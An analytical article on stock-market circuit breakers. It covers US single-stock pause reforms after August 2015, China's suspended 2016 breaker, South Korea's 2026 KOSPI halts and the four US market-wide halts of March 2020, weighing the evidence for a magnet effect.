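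The case that the rules slowed the recovery is much stronger. The narrow bands and auction limits directly prevented trades at higher prices that buyers were willing to pay, so the case doesn't depend on guessing what traders would otherwise have done. This supports fixing how trading restarts, which most of the later reforms did.

### The repairs

Exchanges could make some changes without each other's agreement. On 8 September 2015 NYSE Arca widened the limits on its opening auctions from 5%, 2% and 1% to 10%, 5% and 3%, depending on the fund's price. It planned to do the same for reopening auctions.

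The NYSE changed how it opens stocks. From October 2015 it published order imbalances until each stock opened, even after 9:35. It also proposed requiring market makers to publish a likely price range whenever a stock looked set to open 5% or more from its last price, or 10% on volatile days. It planned to speed up openings by letting them open more stocks electronically. Wilson and colleagues estimated that with the new settings, market makers would have had to open 573 stocks by hand on 24 August instead of 2,647. Faster openings should make the market-wide breaker more reliable, because the index would contain fewer old prices.

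In February 2016 the NYSE stopped accepting stop orders. This probably made little difference, because brokers can hold a customer's stop order themselves and send the exchange a market order when the price reaches the trigger.

The changes to LULD took longer. Amendment 10, which the SEC approved in April 2016, corrected a problem with opening reference prices that the exchanges had been working on before August 2015.

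Amendment 12, which the SEC (2017) approved, ended the ten-minute limit on how long other exchanges had to wait for the listing exchange to reopen a stock. It also barred trading from restarting without price bands. An exchange can use temporary bands until the official ones arrive, which prevents the kind of trading without bands that produced thousands of trades in 2015.

Alongside the amendment, the listing exchanges that reopen stocks electronically adopted today's standard auction, with its extensions and widening limits. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) discusses why the limits widen only in the direction of the imbalance. Suppose an auction can set a price between $81 and $95, but sellers outnumber buyers at every price above $79. The exchange waits, lowers the bottom limit to, say, $77, and leaves the top at $95. More buyers may arrive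 during the wait. If they don't, the auction can match orders at $79 instead of reopening the stock at $81 with many sell orders unfilled.

With wider limits, a stock can reopen far from its last price. In its order on NYSE Arca's auction rules, the SEC nevertheless agreed that traders should not be able to ask the exchange to cancel trades from a reopening auction as erroneous. It reasoned that the gradual, public process made such errors less likely. The ban should also encourage buyers, who no longer have to worry that a purchase will be cancelled after they have resold the shares.

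The SEC (2017) approved Amendment 13 in April 2017 after receiving no comment letters. The amendment made the process easier to follow by requiring the SIP to publish the price on which each reopening auction is based, the auction's current limits and the number of times the exchange has extended the auction. A trader at another firm can then see that a fund is still paused because sellers outnumber buyers at $81, and decide whether to bid.

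These reforms deliberately replace several short pauses with one that may be longer. This is probably good for the paused stock but less clearly good for funds that hold it, because their market makers may go longer without a price for the stock. Wilson and colleagues recognized this risk but expected more reliable reopening prices to outweigh it.

The exchanges left the doubled morning bands in place until the SEC approved their removal in 2019. This was slow, given how many funds had paused after 9:45 while their prices were recovering.

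### Are repeat pauses rarer?

Hughes found that pauses fell by more than 75% after Amendment 10. This is the clearest measured improvement, but it covers all pauses, including those in stocks that paused only once. The evidence on Amendment 12 is weaker because it is only a forecast. A Markets Media article on the amendment's approval reasonably predicted fewer repeat pauses.

In 2025, about 4,000 ETPs together averaged fewer than two pauses a day, according to the LULD Operating Committee, or roughly 450 in the whole year. On 24 August 2015 alone, ETPs had 1,058. However, the total number of pauses on a typical day was 37 in 2025, almost the same as the 39 that the NYSE reported for 2015.

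Yearly averages are a poor test of reforms meant for mornings like 24 August, and the committee does not report how many pauses were repeats. Repeat pauses have probably become rarer, mainly because the new rules remove several of the causes that the NYSE and SEC staff described. A better test would be to compare days before and after the reforms when the market fell about equally fast, and count how often the same fund paused again within, say, ten minutes of reopening.

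## Market halts in China in 2016 and South Korea in 2026

The turmoil in New York on 24 August 2015 followed a crash in Chinese shares. Four months later, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker. The circuit breaker closed the market early on two of its first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended it. South Korea halted its main stock market 11 times in 2026 and never went beyond the first stage of its rule. Both countries' rules combine a short halt after a large fall with an early close after a larger one, so comparing them helps show how much the settings matter.

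### Two early closes in four days

China's rule took effect on 1 January 2016 and was based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges. A move of 5% in either direction from the previous close stopped trading in stocks and index futures for 15 minutes. A move of 7% closed the market for the rest of the day. Individual stocks already had a daily price limit of 10%.

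The first trading day under the rule was 4 January. Both triggers tripped that day, and again three days later:

| | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading stops | about 1:12 p.m. | about 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | about 1:27 p.m. | about 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7%, market closes | about 1:34 p.m. | about 9:59 a.m. |

On 7 January investors could trade for only about 14 minutes. That evening the China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule. Its spokesman, Deng Ge, said the breaker had not been the main cause of the falls but had made them worse, because some investors sold early as the index neared a trigger. Hui Chen, a finance professor, told MIT Sloan that it was "clearly not a successful experiment", but asked whether a different design could have prevented the outcome.

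### How a halt could bring itself on

Deng was describing the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam published an early formal model of it in 1994. Suppose a fund has to sell 100,000 shares today and would normally sell half in the morning and half in the afternoon, because smaller orders push the price down less. If the fund thinks a halt might stop it from selling in the afternoon, it will sell more in the morning, even at a worse price. When many funds do this, the price falls more than it would without the rule and is more likely to reach the trigger.

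*A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) reports that Subrahmanyam, in later papers, preferred halts at officials' discretion to halts at a fixed level, and suggested making the trigger partly random. Traders can't rush to trade ahead of a halt if they don't know what level will trigger it, but they also can't plan for it or check that officials applied it fairly.

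In Subrahmanyam's model, traders hurry because they have a fixed amount to sell. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) also finds a magnet effect, but its investors don't have to sell a fixed amount by a deadline. Its model has two groups of investors who disagree about how well companies will do.

The optimists borrow to buy stock. An optimist with $100 of his own might borrow $50 and hold $150 of stock. While the market is open this is fairly safe, because he can sell a little at a time as the price falls and never owe more than he has. During a halt he can't sell, and a big enough drop in the stock's value before trading resumes would ruin him. He therefore has to sell enough stock to repay the loan before trading stops.

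The pessimists have to buy what he sells, and they will buy only at a price that fits their gloomier view. The price at which the market stops therefore depends on them, even if they own only a small part of the market.

Everyone can foresee this, so the price starts to fall before the halt. As an invented example, suppose a stock would be worth $96 if the market were certain to stay open and $94 if it were about to close. With a 10% chance of a halt, it trades at about $95.80. Then bad news lowers both values by 30 cents and raises the chance of a halt to 50%. The stock now trades at about $94.70, a fall of $1.10. News moves the price more when a halt is near because it also changes the chance of a halt.

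The key result in an early draft of the paper by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) is that the breaker lowers the stock price, makes it more volatile and raises the chance of reaching the trigger. They also found that the extra volatility is greatest when the pessimists own little, because the price normally reflects the optimists' view and has further to fall when the pessimists suddenly set it.

*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) presents a different model, in which the expectation of a halt also feeds back into the price. Sifat and Mohamad report that the model produced a magnet effect under all realistic settings.

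Chen and colleagues' model omits much of the case for halts. Its investors always know the price they will get, so a pause can't help by removing the uncertainty that keeps bargain hunters away in Greenwald and Stein's account. Breakers can still raise or lower investors' overall welfare in the model, depending on whether people trade mainly to share risk or to speculate irrationally, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023). A halt hurts people when it stops them from hedging, but it may help them when it stops them from making foolish bets.

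Halts might also help in a market run, where investors sell because they expect others to sell. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) calls circuit breakers the standard tool against such runs, but a poorly understood one.

### A gap of two percentage points

China's two triggers were only two percentage points apart, so the market reopened from the first halt already close to the second trigger, which would close it until the next day. In Chen and colleagues' model, prices are most volatile near the trigger, and fear of being unable to trade drives the selling. China's first halt put the whole market in that position at once. Investors holding stock with borrowed money had 15 minutes to realize that the next halt could last overnight, and then a few minutes to sell.

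The narrow gap would have caused trouble even without a magnet effect. Suppose a market reopens at its first trigger with 93 minutes of a four-hour trading day left, as China's did on 4 January, and prices then move at random, with no tendency to rise or fall. The chance of reaching the second trigger before the close is then 2Φ(−*d*/*s*). Here *d* is the further percentage fall needed, *s* is the standard deviation of price moves over the time left, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The results depend heavily on the gap:

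| Rule | First two triggers | Chance if a typical day's move is 3% | Chance if it is 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2016 | 5% and 7% | 25% | 57% |
| United States | 7% and 13% | under 0.1% | 7% |
| South Korea | 8% and 15% | under 0.1% | 3% |

Large price moves happen more often than this formula implies, so the true chances are probably higher, especially for the wider gaps. Still, any bad day in China was likely to close the market early, which was unlikely under the other two rules.

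The gap alone does not explain how fast the second trigger tripped. Even with typical daily moves of 6%, a price moving at random would fall the last two points within seven minutes only about 4% of the time. Something was pushing prices down hard after the reopening, which may have been a rush to sell before the close or just heavy selling because of the news.

### Bad news or the rule?

One interpretation is that Chinese share prices would have fallen in January 2016 anyway, and the circuit breaker only determined when trading stopped. On 4 January a private survey showed another month of shrinking factory activity. A six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was due to end on 8 January, and many investors expected a wave of selling. On 7 January the central bank set the yuan's daily reference rate at its lowest in almost five years.

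The weeks after the suspension offer some support to both sides, though two days of large falls are far too few to decide the matter. The CSI 300 fell about 5% on 11 January and about 6% on 26 January, so it could fall that far without a breaker. But it did not lose 7% on either day, even though trading continued until the normal close.

Formal tests haven't settled whether the magnet effect exists either. Sifat and Mohamad list 33 tests from many countries, of which 21 found the effect and 12 did not. Most of the 33 concern price limits on single stocks or futures, because market-wide halts are rare. Nearly all the theory also favors the effect, but Sifat and Mohamad still consider the question open.

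The main difficulty is that a market that has fallen 4% often keeps falling, because of news or because traders follow the trend, and may well quickly pass 5% even if nobody has heard of the trigger. Researchers can't see what the market would have done without the rule, so many compare price moves near a trigger with similar moves that had no trigger nearby. Sifat and Mohamad warn that these substitutes are uncertain and tend to give weak statistical tests. Many older studies also used only closing prices, which can't show whether orders rushed in just before a halt.

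Laboratory markets avoid the problem because an experimenter can run the same market with and without a halt. Lucy Ackert and two colleagues did this and found that traders rushed to place their orders when a halt was close. This is good evidence that traders have a motive to act before a halt, though a laboratory experiment can't measure how strong that motive is among millions of investors with real savings.

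The studies of January 2016 disagree too. Among those Sifat and Mohamad list, one study of China's market-wide breaker found a magnet effect and another did not. A third, using order-book data, found that the halts did not reduce selling pressure and worsened the imbalance between buyers and sellers in individual stocks. A fourth found a mostly calming effect on index futures, except that sudden drops became more likely as the index neared a trigger. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the halts did not stabilize the market and delayed the adjustment of prices.

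The magnet effect probably sped up the last two percentage points of each fall, when sellers had the most to lose by waiting. There is much less reason to think it caused the first 5% of the decline. Either way, the settings were bad, because they turned large but not extraordinary falls into days with almost no trading.

### South Korea's 11 halts

The Korea Exchange halts its main market when the market's index, the KOSPI, stays at least 8% below the previous close for one minute. Trading stops for 20 minutes, and then a 10-minute auction sets a single price for each stock. A fall of 15% triggers a second halt and auction, and a fall of 20% ends the day's trading, as Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) explains. A separate breaker with the same thresholds covers the KOSDAQ, a market of mostly smaller companies. Halts on the exchange also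 apply to Nextrade, a rival venue that opened in 2025.

News reports disagree about how many halts there were in 2026. A Yonhap news agency report in The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) called the halt of 13 July the year's seventh. Yonhap then called the halt of 28 July the seventh as well, in a Korea Times article with the same title (2026). Its count stayed one too low from then on, so The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) gave the halt of 6 November as the tenth. Yoon (2026), in *“Black Friday” as KOSPI Falls Below 5,000*, counted it as the eleventh. Listing the Korea Exchange's halts by date confirms that figure:

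| Date | Reported cause | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | War with Iran | Closed 12.1% down |
| 9 March | War and rising oil prices | Closed 6.0% down |
| 8 June | Losses in US chip shares, fear of higher US interest rates | — |
| 23 June | Profit-taking in chip shares | Closed 10.0% down |
| 26 June | Profit-taking in technology shares | — |
| 7 July | — | Closed 4.9% down |
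| 13 July | US and Iranian strikes over the Strait of Hormuz | — |
| 28 July | Doubts about spending on AI, rising oil prices | Fell more than 8% again the next day |
| 29 July | Doubts about spending on AI | — |
| 15 October | Selling of chip shares | KOSDAQ, also halted, regained about 5% the next day |
| 6 November | Fear that US election results would slow data-center building | Down 7.8% about 15 minutes after reopening |

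*KOSPI's 4% Plunge Triggers Sell-Side Sidecar* (Kim, 2026) reports that the KOSPI fell more than 4% on 20 November, but the exchange paused only program trading. No twelfth halt appears to have occurred by early December.

Prices moved in no consistent direction after trading resumed. The index closed well below the 8% mark on 4 March and on 23 June, when it ended at 8,203.84, according to Edaily's *After the Sidecar, KOSPI Hits the Circuit Breaker* (2026). It closed well above that mark on 9 March and on 7 July, when it recovered to 7,656.31, according to a headline in Edaily's *KOSPI's 8% Plunge Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026). The two recoveries are weak evidence that the halts helped, since sharp falls often reverse without a halt.

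Investors could once expect a large rebound on the next trading day, but that had changed by July, according to Edaily's *Seven Circuit Breakers This Year Alone* (2026). If buyers had come to count on the rebound, its disappearance would give them less reason to step in during a halt.

None of South Korea's halts in 2026 led to a second one on the same day, whereas both of China's did. This fits the calculation about gaps, since the KOSPI had to fall another seven percentage points to reach its next trigger. Korean investors also had less reason to rush to sell before the second halt, because it would have stopped trading for only another 20 minutes, while China's ended the day. It is unclear from this comparison which difference mattered more, or how much the two markets' investors and news contributed.

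### Two companies and a fixed threshold

The choice of index also affected how often trading stopped. Samsung Electronics and the memory-chip maker SK hynix made up about 46% of the main market's value on 6 November, even after months of losses, according to Financial News's *KOSPI Crashes 11% in Two Days* (2026). At 9:48 that morning Samsung was down 8.4% and SK hynix 10.4%, so the two accounted for roughly half of the index's loss. The other companies were down perhaps 6% or 7% on average. An index that gave less weight to the two chip makers might not have fallen 8%.

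An 8% fall was once very rare, but by 20 July the year's seven halts made up more than half of all those in the main market's history. A fixed percentage trigger shares some of the weakness of the points triggers that US exchanges used in 1997, because the same fall may be far less exceptional in a volatile year than in a calm one. Raising the threshold in volatile times would cause fewer interruptions but let prices fall further before a halt.

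Public debate in South Korea has mostly been about a different device, the "sidecar", which stops program trading for five minutes. On the main market, it is triggered when KOSPI 200 futures move 5% and stay there for a minute. Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, counted 49 sidecars on the main market by late September, compared with 26 in all of 2008.

Critics quoted in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) think orders pile up during a sidecar and arrive in a rush when it ends. They also suspect a small magnet effect, in which investors hurry to trade before the pause. On 28 and 29 July, sidecars were triggered early in the day, and the market kept falling until the circuit breaker halted trading.

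Those two days don't show that sidecars are useless, since a day on which one worked would not end in a market-wide halt. But sidecars have an obvious weakness, because they stop program orders in one direction while ordinary investors and the futures market can keep selling. The NYSE had a similar problem in May 2010, when it slowed trading in its stocks and other exchanges did not. The United States had its own sidecar from 1988 and abolished it in 1999.

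Shin Se-don, an economist at Sookmyung Women's University, told Lee that the market had overheated and some correction was inevitable. By 6 November the main market had fallen 44% from its peak. Repeated 20-minute halts could not have prevented a decline that took months, and the rule is not meant to prevent one.

*“68 Times This Year Alone”* (Park, 2026) reports that the Korea Exchange has rejected calls to abolish the sidecar for now, arguing that it still keeps shocks in the futures market from spreading to stocks. Outside experts want the sidecar revised. Neither the exchange nor the government appears to have announced a review of the circuit-breaker thresholds of 8%, 15% and 20%.

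## March 2020: four market-wide halts in the United States

In March 2020, the US market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in eight trading days. Its previous halt was in 1997, and it has tripped far less often than South Korea's. The March 2020 halts are still the only ones under the settings that US exchanges adopted after the Flash Crash, so they provide most of the evidence on how the current rule works.

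### The settings and what they replaced

The current version took effect in 2013. It stops trading after smaller falls than the previous version did, but usually for less time:

| | From 1998 | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Dow (30 companies) | S&P 500 |
| Level 1 | 10% fall: one hour, or 30 minutes from 2:00 p.m. | 7% fall: 15 minutes |
| Level 2 | 20% fall: two hours, one hour from 1:00 p.m., or the rest of the day after 2:00 p.m. | 13% fall: 15 minutes |
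| Level 3 | 30% fall: rest of the day | 20% fall: rest of the day |
| No Level 1 halt | After 2:30 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |

If the S&P 500 closes at 5,000, the next day's triggers are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. The SIP calculates these levels each morning. Under the old rule, the exchanges converted the percentages into points only once a quarter, so a trigger could drift from its stated percentage as the Dow moved.

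Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day, so if the index rebounds after a Level 1 halt and then falls through 7% again, trading continues. The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 came after the old 2:30 p.m. cut-off for Level 1, so the old rule would not have halted trading even if the Dow had fallen the full 10%.

### Four halts in eight trading days

The fullest account of the halts is the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the stock exchanges and FINRA prepared at the SEC's request. The falls in this table are from the previous day's close:

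| | 9 March | 12 March | 16 March | 18 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading stopped | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12:56:17 p.m. |
| Reopening auctions began | 9:49:13 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. |
| S&P 500 at its lowest | −8.01% | −9.58% | −12.18% | −9.83% |
| S&P 500 at the close | −7.6% | −9.5% | −12% | −5.2% |

Over the weekend before the first halt, more people died of COVID-19 in Italy, and oil prices collapsed after Saudi Arabia said it would pump more. When trading resumed after the halt on Monday 9 March, the index recovered until it was only 5.5% down, but it lost those gains by the close. Health authorities had declared a pandemic by 12 March, when the index again recovered a little after the halt and then fell further. It rose 9.3% the next day.

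On Sunday 15 March the Federal Reserve cut interest rates to nearly zero. The market still reached the trigger one second after it opened on Monday. Prices were lower when trading resumed, recovered during the day, and then dropped in the last 35 minutes after President Trump said the virus might not be under control until July or August.

The halt on 18 March was the only one that followed a normal morning of trading. The index rose at first, began to fall at about 10:45 and reached the trigger more than two hours later. It fell further after the halt, then recovered almost half of its loss before the close.

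### Did the machinery work?

The halts promptly stopped trading in all of the more than 9,000 listed stocks and funds. On each of the four days, the NYSE had opened a conference call with the other exchanges and the regulators before the index fell 7%. CME relied on this call because it does not receive the SIP's messages. Its staff stopped futures trading by hand when they heard about the halt, about a minute after stock trading stopped. According to the Working Group, about 4,400 index futures and options contracts traded during those delays, and CME let the trades stand. That was a small amount, but a minute is a long time for programs that trade in fractions of a second.

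The index also lagged current prices. After August 2015 its provider began to use prices from all exchanges instead of only the listing exchange, which fixed part of the problem that had kept the breaker from tripping that day. But a stock that had not yet traded anywhere still counted at its previous closing price. Connault shows that on 9 March an index of current prices would have stopped the market at 9:30:01, more than four minutes earlier than the official index did. The fund SPY was already down more than 7% by about 9:10, in premarket trading. The official index showed a loss of only 3.6% at 9:30:01 and 5.6% two seconds later, when all 135 of its Nasdaq-listed stocks had traded but only 200 of the 369 listed on the NYSE had.

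For some stocks, the halt also lasted much longer than 15 minutes. The restaurant company Yum! Brands had not traded before the halt on 9 March, and its first trade came at 9:51:33. The last S&P 500 stock to start trading did so at 10:03:44.

Connault raises a more basic problem with what traders could see during the halt. The SIP published almost nothing, because there were no trades and no valid best bid or offer. The order books kept changing, but only traders who paid for the exchanges' own data feeds could follow them. Greenwald and Stein's case for halts depends on buyers seeing the orders that have gathered, so a halt probably attracts fewer buyers when only subscribers can see those orders.

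He also doubts that trading programs need 15 minutes, since a computer can run an auction almost at once. A long halt makes sense if people use it to intervene. He found some signs that they did, such as many orders disappearing together when nothing else was happening in the market. But he thought only the traders could say whether the time had been useful.

### The exchanges' verdict

The Working Group concluded that the halts "appear to have had the intended effect of calming volatility" and had done no harm. Its members came from the exchanges and FINRA, with advisers from BlackRock, Morgan Stanley and the trading firms Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street and Virtu. The exchanges were judging their own rule, which they wanted the SEC to make permanent. The trading firms' interests were more mixed, since a halt stops their business, but none of the advisers came from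 outside the industry.

The group measured volatility by how far the midpoint between a stock's best bid and best offer moved from one second to the next. It compared the four days with halts to January 2020 and to the other days between 24 February and 1 May, when markets were turbulent but did not halt. The midpoints moved more on the four days than in either period, but the movements shrank soon after trading resumed.

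It is less clear how much they shrank, because the group gave two different accounts. In its analysis, it wrote that volatility had settled at about the level of the other turbulent days, and that only exchange-traded products had come close to January's calm. In its conclusions, it wrote that volatility had returned to about January's level, without limiting this to exchange-traded products. The first account implies a much smaller drop in volatility.

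Three of the halts also came within six minutes of the open, when prices normally move most. Volatility would probably have fallen over the next half hour on those days even without a halt.

The auctions provide better evidence that the halts did not drive traders away. On the three mornings, the opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as an average opening auction in January. January's volume was easy to match, though, because trading was much heavier by March. On 28 February, for example, 19.4 billion shares changed hands, then the second-highest daily total ever. Firms trading on their own account, which the group used as a rough guide to market makers, also had a smaller share of the reopening auctions than of the opening ones.

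Depth, or the number of shares available at the best bid and offer, was unusually low early on the mornings of the first three halts. On 18 March, it was close to its January level in most groups of securities between 12:50 and 12:55, just before the halt. After the 1997 halts, SEC staff had argued that the breaker should be reserved for falls that threaten to exhaust the market's buyers. Judged by this depth, the market on 18 March was not near that point. But depth at the best prices is a poor guide to how many orders are waiting at other prices. On 6 May 2010, the nearest bids for the E-mini held steady while the rest disappeared.

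Only three S&P 500 stocks were in a limit-up/limit-down pause before the halt on 9 March 2020, one before the halt on 18 March and none before the halts on the other two days. The NYSE's idea of stopping the market when enough stocks had paused would not have helped. The August 2015 crash caused more than a thousand pauses but no market-wide halt, so the two mechanisms evidently respond to different kinds of trouble.

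After the reopenings, more stocks paused at the top of their price bands than at the bottom. Exchange-traded products were less likely to pause if their listing exchange could extend the reopening auction and widen its price limits, as NYSE Arca and a Cboe exchange did. Nasdaq did not do this after market-wide halts at the time but has since adopted the practice. Although the exchanges list different funds, this comparison supports the post-2015 auction reforms more directly than the yearly count of pauses does.

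The group had less basis for its claim that the halts did no harm. It did not estimate what investors lost by being unable to trade, and it did not measure bid-ask spreads, which other studies found had widened.

### What other researchers found

A study by the World Federation of Exchanges, an international trade group, reached a conclusion close to that of the US exchanges, which have a similar interest in the answer. It used detailed trade and quote records for stocks at the bottom of the S&P 500 and stocks just outside it. The study found that, on average, returns steadied after the halts, selling pressure eased and prices reflected more information.

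Comparing stocks on either side of the index boundary is a good way to test whether index funds made matters worse, and apparently they did not. But the halts stopped both groups at once, so this comparison can't show what would have happened without a halt. For that, the study compares the minutes before each halt with the minutes after it, which has the same weakness here as for single stocks.

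Accounts of the study differ on whether trading became more expensive. Investment Executive reported that the gap between bids and offers widened after the halts, as market makers protected themselves against uncertainty. The Australian exchange operator ASX, in *An Australian perspective on circuit breakers and market quality*, reported lower trading costs. Both could be right if they refer to different measures or periods. The wider gap fits better with the study's finding that market makers were more reluctant to trade after market-wide halts than after single-stock pauses.

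Li and Yao (2023), in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, tried to separate the effect of the halts from the general turmoil. They used a difference-in-differences method, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group. If volatility rose by 10 points after a halt and by 6 points in a comparable market without one, the estimated effect of the halt is 4 points.

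Li and Yao found that volatility and the gap between bids and offers increased immediately after trading resumed. Trading volume also increased, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen most. They concluded that the halts helped stabilize the market despite the initial volatility.

This pattern is plausible and close to what European regulators found for single-stock halts. It is also compatible with the exchanges' finding that volatility soon subsided, if the increase in volatility was brief. The buying is the most encouraging result for supporters of halts, because Greenwald and Stein predicted it. It is harder to say whether the halts caused the buying, because they stopped trading in every US stock and left none for comparison at the same moment. A comparison with other days or other countries would be affected by different news.

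### Did the 7% trigger attract sellers?

In 2016 an SEC advisory committee wanted to raise the first trigger to 10%, partly because of reports from China that selling had intensified as prices approached the limit. The Working Group thought March 2020 had resolved this concern. On 11 March the index fell by at most 6.07%. On the four halt days its lows were all different, and none reached 13%. The one Working Group member who had also served on the subcommittee that proposed the 10% trigger agreed that the change was no longer needed.

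This evidence is weaker than it looks. SPY had already fallen more than 7% before the market opened on 9 March, and the index reached the trigger in one second on 16 March, so sellers on those mornings could hardly have been rushing to sell before the market reached the trigger. The fall on 12 March left less than six minutes of trading to study. Only the slow decline on 18 March and the near miss on 11 March provide much of a test.

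The fact that the index never fell 13% on these days is also weak evidence against a magnet effect. If prices move at random after a halt and a typical day's move is 6%, the formula used earlier for China gives about a 23% chance of a second halt on each of the first three days and about 6% on 18 March. Under those assumptions, the market would avoid a second halt on all four days about 43% of the time. A moderate magnet effect would lower that figure, but not by enough to detect in four days of data.

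On 16 March, the S&P 500 came closest to the 13% decline that triggers a Level 2 halt, probably during the late-afternoon drop that followed Trump's remarks. That drop began at about 3:25 p.m., when the rule no longer allowed a Level 2 halt, so if the index reached its low then, it did not test the second trigger.

In *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, Laura Kodres of MIT's Golub Center for Finance and Policy reached a different conclusion from the same four days. She observed that the falls were large and seemed to speed up toward the threshold. She thought that the halts had slowed the selling without stopping it, and that a magnet effect was present. But she was writing soon afterward and acknowledged that it was hard to know what prices would have done without the rule. Prices can fall faster as they approach the 7% threshold because sellers fear a halt or because they are reacting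 to worse news, and the price pattern is the same in both cases.

The World Federation of Exchanges has the most direct evidence, because its researchers examined trading just before the halts. Traders tended to hold back from aggressive orders rather than rush to trade. This agrees with the study of the 2010 single-stock trial, in which informed traders grew cautious near the trigger.

On balance, the US evidence counts against a strong magnet effect at 7%. One reason may be that the halt is short, as it is in South Korea. In 1997, when most firms thought they had seen a magnet effect, the second trigger closed the market for the day. The 20% trigger still closes the market for the day, and the exchanges said they could draw no conclusion about it.

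### Why four halts can't isolate the effect

All four halts took place during the same crisis, while other events were also moving prices. Central banks promised support over the weekend before 2 March, and the market rose 4.6% that day. The Federal Reserve cut rates to near zero the day before the third halt. On 17 March it announced a lending program to support short-term debt markets, the Trump administration backed direct payments to the public, and the market rose 6%. The next day the market fell 7%, triggering the fourth halt. Crediting the halts with a recovery, or blaming them for a further fall, requires separating their effect from the effects of these other events.

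Sharp falls also often ease by themselves, so a better comparison would use similar mornings when trading continued. The nearest US example is 24 August 2015, when SPY fell about as far as the market did on 9 March 2020 and rebounded within minutes without a market-wide halt. The market also rebounded on 9 March, after a 15-minute halt, but one pair of mornings isn't enough to show whether the halt made any difference.

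European exchanges offer another comparison, because they pause single stocks but have no market-wide breaker. Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) reports that London's FTSE 100 fell 7.6% on 9 March and 10.9% on 12 March. The S&P 500 fell 7.6% and 9.5% on the same days. Italy's main index fell 17% on 12 March. The comparison is rough, because the companies and economies differ and London's prices respond to New York's. Still, the figures give little reason to think that the US halts greatly changed the size of the daily losses.

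Kodres gives two reasons why halts may be worth having even if they don't calm prices. The first is that traders might change their minds when a halt makes them review their orders, although she thought this unlikely. The second is that a halt gives the market's systems time to catch up. A futures clearinghouse, for example, can call for more cash and check whether its members can still pay. She argued that if investors suspect their orders aren't being handled properly, mistrust will add to the panic and become a bigger problem than falling prices. Her second reason seems stronger, since it would apply even if every seller were right to sell. But the studies of March 2020 covered mostly prices and quotes, so they provide little evidence about it.

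### Halting at the opening bell

The three early halts raised the question of whether trading should stop so soon after the open. The Working Group and an earlier task force considered starting the rule at 9:45, using a higher trigger for the first 15 minutes, or ignoring the 7% level if futures had already fallen that far overnight. They rejected all three options, arguing that the first minutes are often the most volatile and that next time the news might break at 9:29 instead of overnight. After the 9 March halt, some task force members doubted that such early halts were useful, but they changed their minds as more halts followed and traders got used to them.

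The trading firm Optiver disagreed in *Market-wide circuit breakers*. It thought the halts had worked well overall, but that the one on 16 March had caused a needless delay by forcing two auctions 15 minutes apart. Optiver proposed measuring falls after the open from the opening price, with triggers at perhaps 4%, 8% and 12%. A market that opened 8% down would keep trading unless it fell a further 4%, to about 11.7% below the previous close.

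This proposal has some appeal because, after a weekend of bad news, sellers have already had time to think, and another 15 minutes may add little. However, the vast majority of S&P 500 stocks had not completed an opening auction on their listing exchange when trading stopped on 16 March, so most had one late auction rather than two. Optiver's rule would also need a reliable opening level for the index, which was hard to obtain on 9 March, when some stocks took more than half an hour to start trading.

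The exchanges also considered replacing the S&P 500 as the benchmark for halts with a traded product, such as SPY or the E-mini. Either would have given an earlier signal on 9 March. They kept the index because one large order can distort the price of a single product. On 21 December 2020, for example, a burst of orders pushed SPY from about $365 to $378.46 and back to $367.50 in less than a second. A similar drop could halt the whole market by mistake.

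S&P Dow Jones Indices is the only company that calculates the index. It runs the calculation at three data centers, in New Jersey, Chicago and London, but had no fully independent backup. The Working Group called this a single point of failure and recommended that a separate organization also calculate the index, which the company said it intended to arrange. The group's other recommendations were to make the rule permanent without changes, stop venues from reporting trades after a halt begins, and require the most important trading firms to join yearly tests.

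### Futures stuck at 5%

The worst coordination problem occurred before the stock market opened. Overnight, CME did not allow the E-mini to trade more than 5% below its reference price. Unlike a halt, this limit still allowed trades at or above the limit price. On 9, 12 and 16 March the E-mini fell to its limit and stayed there.

A future stuck at its −5% limit shows only that the 500 companies have lost at least 5% of their value since the day before, even if the actual loss is 8%. SPY had no such limit and kept falling. According to Optiver, the two were at times more than two percentage points apart. SPY normally accounted for about 4% of the combined trading in such products, but its share rose to about 20% during these periods. Investors who could trade only futures could not hedge at a realistic price until the limit ended at 9:30. Each time, the E-mini then dropped to the level that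 SPY had already reached.

Optiver makes money by trading, so it wants markets to stay open, but these price gaps are good evidence that the limit didn't work. It neither stopped the fall nor gave buyers time to gather for an auction. It also left stock traders unsure whether the market would open 5% down or 7% down, which would determine whether they could trade.

CME, which had taken part in the task force, adopted two of the group's recommendations on 12 October 2020. It widened the overnight limit from 5% to 7%, to match the first trigger for stocks, and added a second, moving limit of 3.5%. Futures also now resume 10 minutes into a daytime Level 1 or Level 2 halt, five minutes before stocks can reopen.

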